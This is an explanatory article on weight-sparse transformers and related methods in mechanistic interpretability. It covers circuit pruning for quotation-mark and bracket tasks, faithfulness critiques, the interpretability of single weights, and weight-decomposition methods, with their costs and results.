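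In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to every channel (dimension) of the residual stream. In a weight-sparse transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to only a few channels. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up scarce connections, so training discourages it. Mixture-of-experts models are not sparse in this sense, because almost none of their weights are zero.

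### Holding weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2, most with eight layers and a width of 2,048, on Python code written by other OpenAI models. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and usually fell steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. A weight set to zero could become nonzero again, because training still computed an update for it and kept the updated weight if it was large enough.

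The models also limit activations, but less strictly, allowing about one in four to be nonzero at each point. A separate dense table predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the sparse weights do not have to store common pairs of tokens.

Weight sparsity removes most of the spurious connections that superposition creates between unrelated features in dense models. Leo Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that he accepts having to train new models because their circuits are "really clean".

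### Finding a circuit by pruning

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A node in these circuits is a single neuron, one point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel, or one channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values. An edge is a single nonzero weight. These nodes are much smaller than those in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, which are whole attention heads.

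To find a circuit, they gave each node a switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text. They then trained the switches to minimise

task loss + λ × (number of nodes left on)

where λ sets how much each extra node costs. A switch that is either on or off has no useful gradient, so they used the gradient of a smooth curve in its place. They kept the smallest circuit that reached a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

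One of the tasks is to close a string with the right quotation mark. Python code that begins `print("hello` must continue with `")`, while `print('hello` needs `')`. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP read the opening token. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
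2. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as its key. Its query is constant, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's output as its value. It therefore copies a positive number to the end of the string after a double mark and a negative number after a single one.
4. A positive number raises the logit of `")`, and a negative number raises the logit of `')`.

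This explanation covers individual weights and includes the MLP, which Wang and colleagues left unexplained in GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues checked whether the query can be treated as a constant. Fixing it on all the training text raised the loss by 0.000026, while removing the head's output raised the loss by 0.000147.

The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less optimistic about a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, whose six main channels have 283 edges. They chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, spending about a day on each.

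### Circuit size and faithfulness

Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a dense model that predicted ordinary code about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given task loss.

The circuits passed both tests needed to isolate a circuit. They did the tasks with every other node fixed at its average value, and the model did much worse when the researchers ablated only the circuit. The search method partly guarantees the first result, because it looks for nodes that can do the task alone. It also optimizes for correct answers rather than agreement with the original model, so it could find a circuit that solves the task differently from the way the model does.

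In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) found that pruning can produce a circuit for a task the model had no reason to learn. Drori trained two-layer models on children's stories, with about 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights in the sparse ones, and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which a sentence about a girl must end in "when" and one about a boy must end in "is". A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% right. Choosing between "he" and "she" took about 10 nodes.

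In another test, the model completed sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The two names in the pruning prompts always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs found a circuit that did well on the original prompts. Many of these circuits almost always failed when both names had the same gender.

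Some nodes also behaved differently in the circuit than in the full model. One node distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. Normalisation contributed to the problem, as it does in self-repair, because pruning shrinks the residual stream. Holding the normalisation factor fixed made the circuits much larger.

Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Drori also set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average value, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would fail a stricter test, which gives irrelevant nodes values from other text and treats nodes with the same supposed meaning as interchangeable.

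### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that scattered nonzero weights do not fit into the dense blocks of numbers that an H100 chip multiplies fastest. The chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits. Another reason is that training still computes updates for all the weights, including those at zero. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they think that sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones and that training a frontier model this way is infeasible.

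The models are small by current standards. According to *circuit sparsity*, the documentation for OpenAI's code, the model with the quotation-mark circuit has 118 million parameters and the one with the bracket circuit has 475 million, counting those that are zero. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes this as a challenge.

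Within that range, when Gao and colleagues widened a model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its predictions improved and its circuits shrank. Doubling the width doubles the number of neurons, so each neuron has half as many connections. In the Pythia models, by contrast, circuits tended to contain more parts as the models grew. Gao and colleagues' result depends on keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, because allowing more of them at the same width improves predictions but makes circuits larger. More training generally had the same two effects.

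Gao's team therefore has a more modest aim. In the post announcing *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao says the team hopes eventually to train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Researchers might learn from the circuits in such a model what to look for in larger ones.

### Whether dense models work the same way

This plan depends on sparse and dense models solving tasks in similar ways. A dense model can use superposition and spread a computation over many weights, while a sparse model must use few connections. Training could therefore produce different algorithms in the two, and an explanation of the sparse model might then be wrong for the dense models people use.

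Gao and colleagues present evidence that sparse and dense models use similar algorithms. Tokens that are hard for a sparse model to predict are mostly also hard for a dense one, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. However, models with different algorithms could easily predict the same tokens poorly.

Their other evidence comes from the bracket circuit. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the researchers predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The model made this mistake even without pruning, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence because the prediction came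 from the circuit. But it concerns one task, and a dense model could lose track of brackets in a long list for some other reason.

### Bridges to an existing model

Gao and colleagues also tried to make a sparse model compute in the same way as a particular dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate between the two models' activations before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge converts dense activations into sparse ones by applying a linear map and keeping only the largest values. It uses another linear map to convert sparse activations into dense ones.

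Training rewards accurate translation at each point. It also runs hybrids of the two models, in which one model processes the text up to some layer and the other takes over, and rewards them for matching the dense model's predictions. Ideally every possible mixture of layers would work, but two models with four attention layers and four MLPs each can be mixed in 2⁸ = 256 ways, so the researchers trained only on hybrids that switch once.

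A bridge allows someone to find a meaningful channel in the sparse model and change the corresponding activations in the dense one. Suppose that the channel has the value a on the actual prompt and a′ on a version with the other kind of quotation mark. If r is the vector that the bridge assigns to this channel, the experimenter adds

s × (a′ − a) × r

to the dense model's activations, where s is a strength between 0 and 1. In a four-layer dense model, changing the channel for the type of quotation mark in this way sharply raised the probability of a single mark after a string that had opened with a double one. In a second test, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon after `return True`, where it does not belong, but the effect was weaker.

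These tests show that the two models represent the same information in ways a bridge can translate, but not that the dense model processes that information through the same circuit. The researchers also selected the channels by hand and reported only two tasks.

Bridges matter for frontier models because developers will not retrain those models at hundreds of times the cost. Gao and colleagues think a sparse model that covers everything a frontier model does would also be too expensive. They suggest training a sparse counterpart only on an important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, but have not tried this.

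### Explaining single weights

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether a short description is enough to identify when a weight matters across all of a model's usual text.

Researchers set one MLP weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. They gave those passages to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short computer programs. In a model trained on stories, for example, one weight affected predictions near words such as "called" and "shouted".

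A good rule should apply exactly where the weight matters. Suppose that removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule does not apply leaves an increase of 0.008, the opposite rule recovers 20%. The rule's score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text.

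Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each rule on the text used to write it and on new text. The strictest test required a reliably high average over ten new samples. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
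| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and were trained on the same stories. On the strictest test, the share of weights that were interpretable was about six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. Pythia-70M was trained on much more varied text, which may have made its weights harder to describe.

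In both sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the strictest test. Even in the best model, most nonzero weights have no adequate description. A rule specifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, and removing weights one at a time can miss those that have a backup.

### Taking apart the weights of existing models

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their method to dense models once researchers find better units than raw weights. One way to look for such units is parameter decomposition, which splits a trained model's weight matrices into simple components. Braun and colleagues proposed the first version in 2025, and Bushnaq and colleagues made it more practical later that year. Researchers then applied the newer version to a single layer of GPT-2 small.

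Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to decompose a whole language model in this way. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix W approximately as

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each component reads one direction, v, from its input and writes one direction, u, to its output. The matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share dimensions.

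Training is meant to find components of which only a few are needed on any one input, so that the others should be removable in any combination without changing the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues tested random combinations in their 2025 version, but they now search for the combination that changes the output most. This makes it harder to obtain a misleading circuit by removing parts whose effects happen to cancel. A commenter on Drori's post recommends the same precaution for pruning sparse models.

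Many of the attention components they found span several heads, so a circuit made of whole heads would have cut across them. They traced circuits for choosing pronouns and closing brackets, and edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts words for emotions.

This method has not worked well on larger models so far. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix in Gemma 2 2B. They showed a language model four passages that activated one component and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 20% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 62% for components from their own method.

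Cao and colleagues train components to reproduce the output of the matrix they are decomposing, so the training signal does not pass through all the later layers. They also tie each component to a feature of the model's activations. The largest model they used was Qwen3-8B, in which they decomposed one attention matrix. In GPT-2 small, they recovered components for several steps of the indirect-object circuit, including detecting the repeated name and inhibiting the subject, without specifying which heads to look for.

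*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines decomposition with sparse weights. The method approximates a dense matrix W as a product AB, where most entries of A and B are zero, so each unit between A and B reads from and writes to only a few channels. A search algorithm fits the two matrices to a small sample of the model's activations, so there is no separate network to train. For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, fitting on a few thousand tokens kept the model's loss close to the original, while transcoders needed about a million.

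Yan and colleagues again replaced one MLP matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model they tested. The resulting circuits needed fewer connections than those found with transcoders. But the rest of the model ran normally, so the experiment isolated only that matrix's part in a task, not the whole circuit.

They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2 small. The approximation errors accumulated from layer to layer, so they then adjusted the remaining nonzero weights with further training. The table compares the result with a sparse model that they trained from scratch, following Gao and colleagues:

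| Model | Tokens used | Nonzero weights | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed GPT-2 small | 4.2 million | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| The same, after further training | 20.6 million | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse model trained from scratch | 2,884 million | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

Decomposition reached the same loss with less than 1% of the tokens, not counting the text OpenAI originally trained GPT-2 on. The further training also changes the weights, so a circuit in the decomposed model may differ from the one in the original. Yan and colleagues measured each circuit against the decomposed model's own performance, which does not test for such differences.

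On two of four tasks, including the indirect-object task, ablating the circuit from the sparse model trained from scratch did little or no harm. This appears to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that their circuits were necessary, but Yan and colleagues used different tasks and chose nodes with a gradient estimate instead of trained switches. Gao and colleagues had found that such estimates give much larger circuits for the same task loss, so this method may have disadvantaged the sparse model.
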